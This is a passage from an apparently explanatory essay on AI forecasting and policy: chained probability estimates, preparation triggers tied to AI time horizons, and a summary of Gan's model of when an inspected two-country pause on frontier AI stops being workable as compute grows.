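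A forecast about strategy depends on that further step. If someone assigns 60% to early automation of AI research, 60% to acceleration if that happens, and 60% to the gains extending to strategy if both happen, the probability of all three is about 22%. AI could still surpass human strategists by a slower route. Writing out the steps shows which one a new result affects. A better score on a coding benchmark, for example, might raise the first probability a lot and leave the last unchanged.

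**Organisations can tie their plans to things they can observe.** For example, an organisation may need 12 months to prepare for AI with a work-year time horizon. On the slow curve, it can wait to start preparing until the time horizon reaches 610 hours. It has to start at about 200 hours if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and at about 60 hours on the accelerating curve. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is 40 hours, less than one doubling below the lowest of these triggers.

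Starting at 60 hours is safe on all three curves, but if the slow curve is right, the organisation will have started almost two years too early. It makes sense to start with cheap, reversible preparations and save expensive ones for a later trigger. Mowshowitz similarly warns against plans that need more time than a fast 2027 would allow, and against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, governments usually reacted slowly and were still dealing with one generation of AI when the next arrived. An agreed trigger could reduce that delay, because the argument about what to do would happen beforehand.

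For strategic decisions, a company's own records would be a better trigger than METR's tasks. Before each decision, managers could write down an AI model's recommendation next to their own, then compare the two as results come in. They would have to start with decisions whose results are known within months, and the record would always lag behind the newest model. But it would show how well the model's recommendations work in the company's own market, with its own information.

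### An agreement that runs out of time

The growth rate can also determine how long people have to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the development of frontier AI. One country is six months ahead, and both keep adding computing power during the pause. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but the longer a country waited before secretly resuming development, the more computing power it would have and the faster it could advance.

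In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months. If the lagging country broke the agreement on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it broke the agreement after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The leader would have that long to discover the breach and respond.

Inspectors discover a breach at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they do so within a catch-up time of w months is

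1 − exp(−m·w)

With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, cheating is not worthwhile if inspections produce at least 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the catch-up time in months, so a shorter catch-up time requires more inspection. But neither country would accept more than about 0.056 findings a month, because beyond that point the agreement's costs would exceed its benefits. Both conditions can hold only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. It falls below that in month 18.9 of the pause, and the agreement is then no longer in both countries' interest.

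If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement stops being workable in month 10.9. Halving the cost of inspection keeps it workable longer, until month 31.8. If the two countries have equal compute but one is still six months behind in capability, the catch-up time is already only 4.4 months at the start, and the agreement never works at the original inspection cost. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the months are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last.

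A fixed rule can fail even if both sides follow it. Inspections that take ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough on the first day of the pause, when catching up takes 12 months, but too slow a year later, when it takes 8.6 months. Gan suggests tightening the standard for detection and response over time, or setting an earlier date for ending the pause. Negotiators could also link the standard to the amount of compute that inspectors count in each country, so they would not have to agree in advance whether compute will double every three months or every six.
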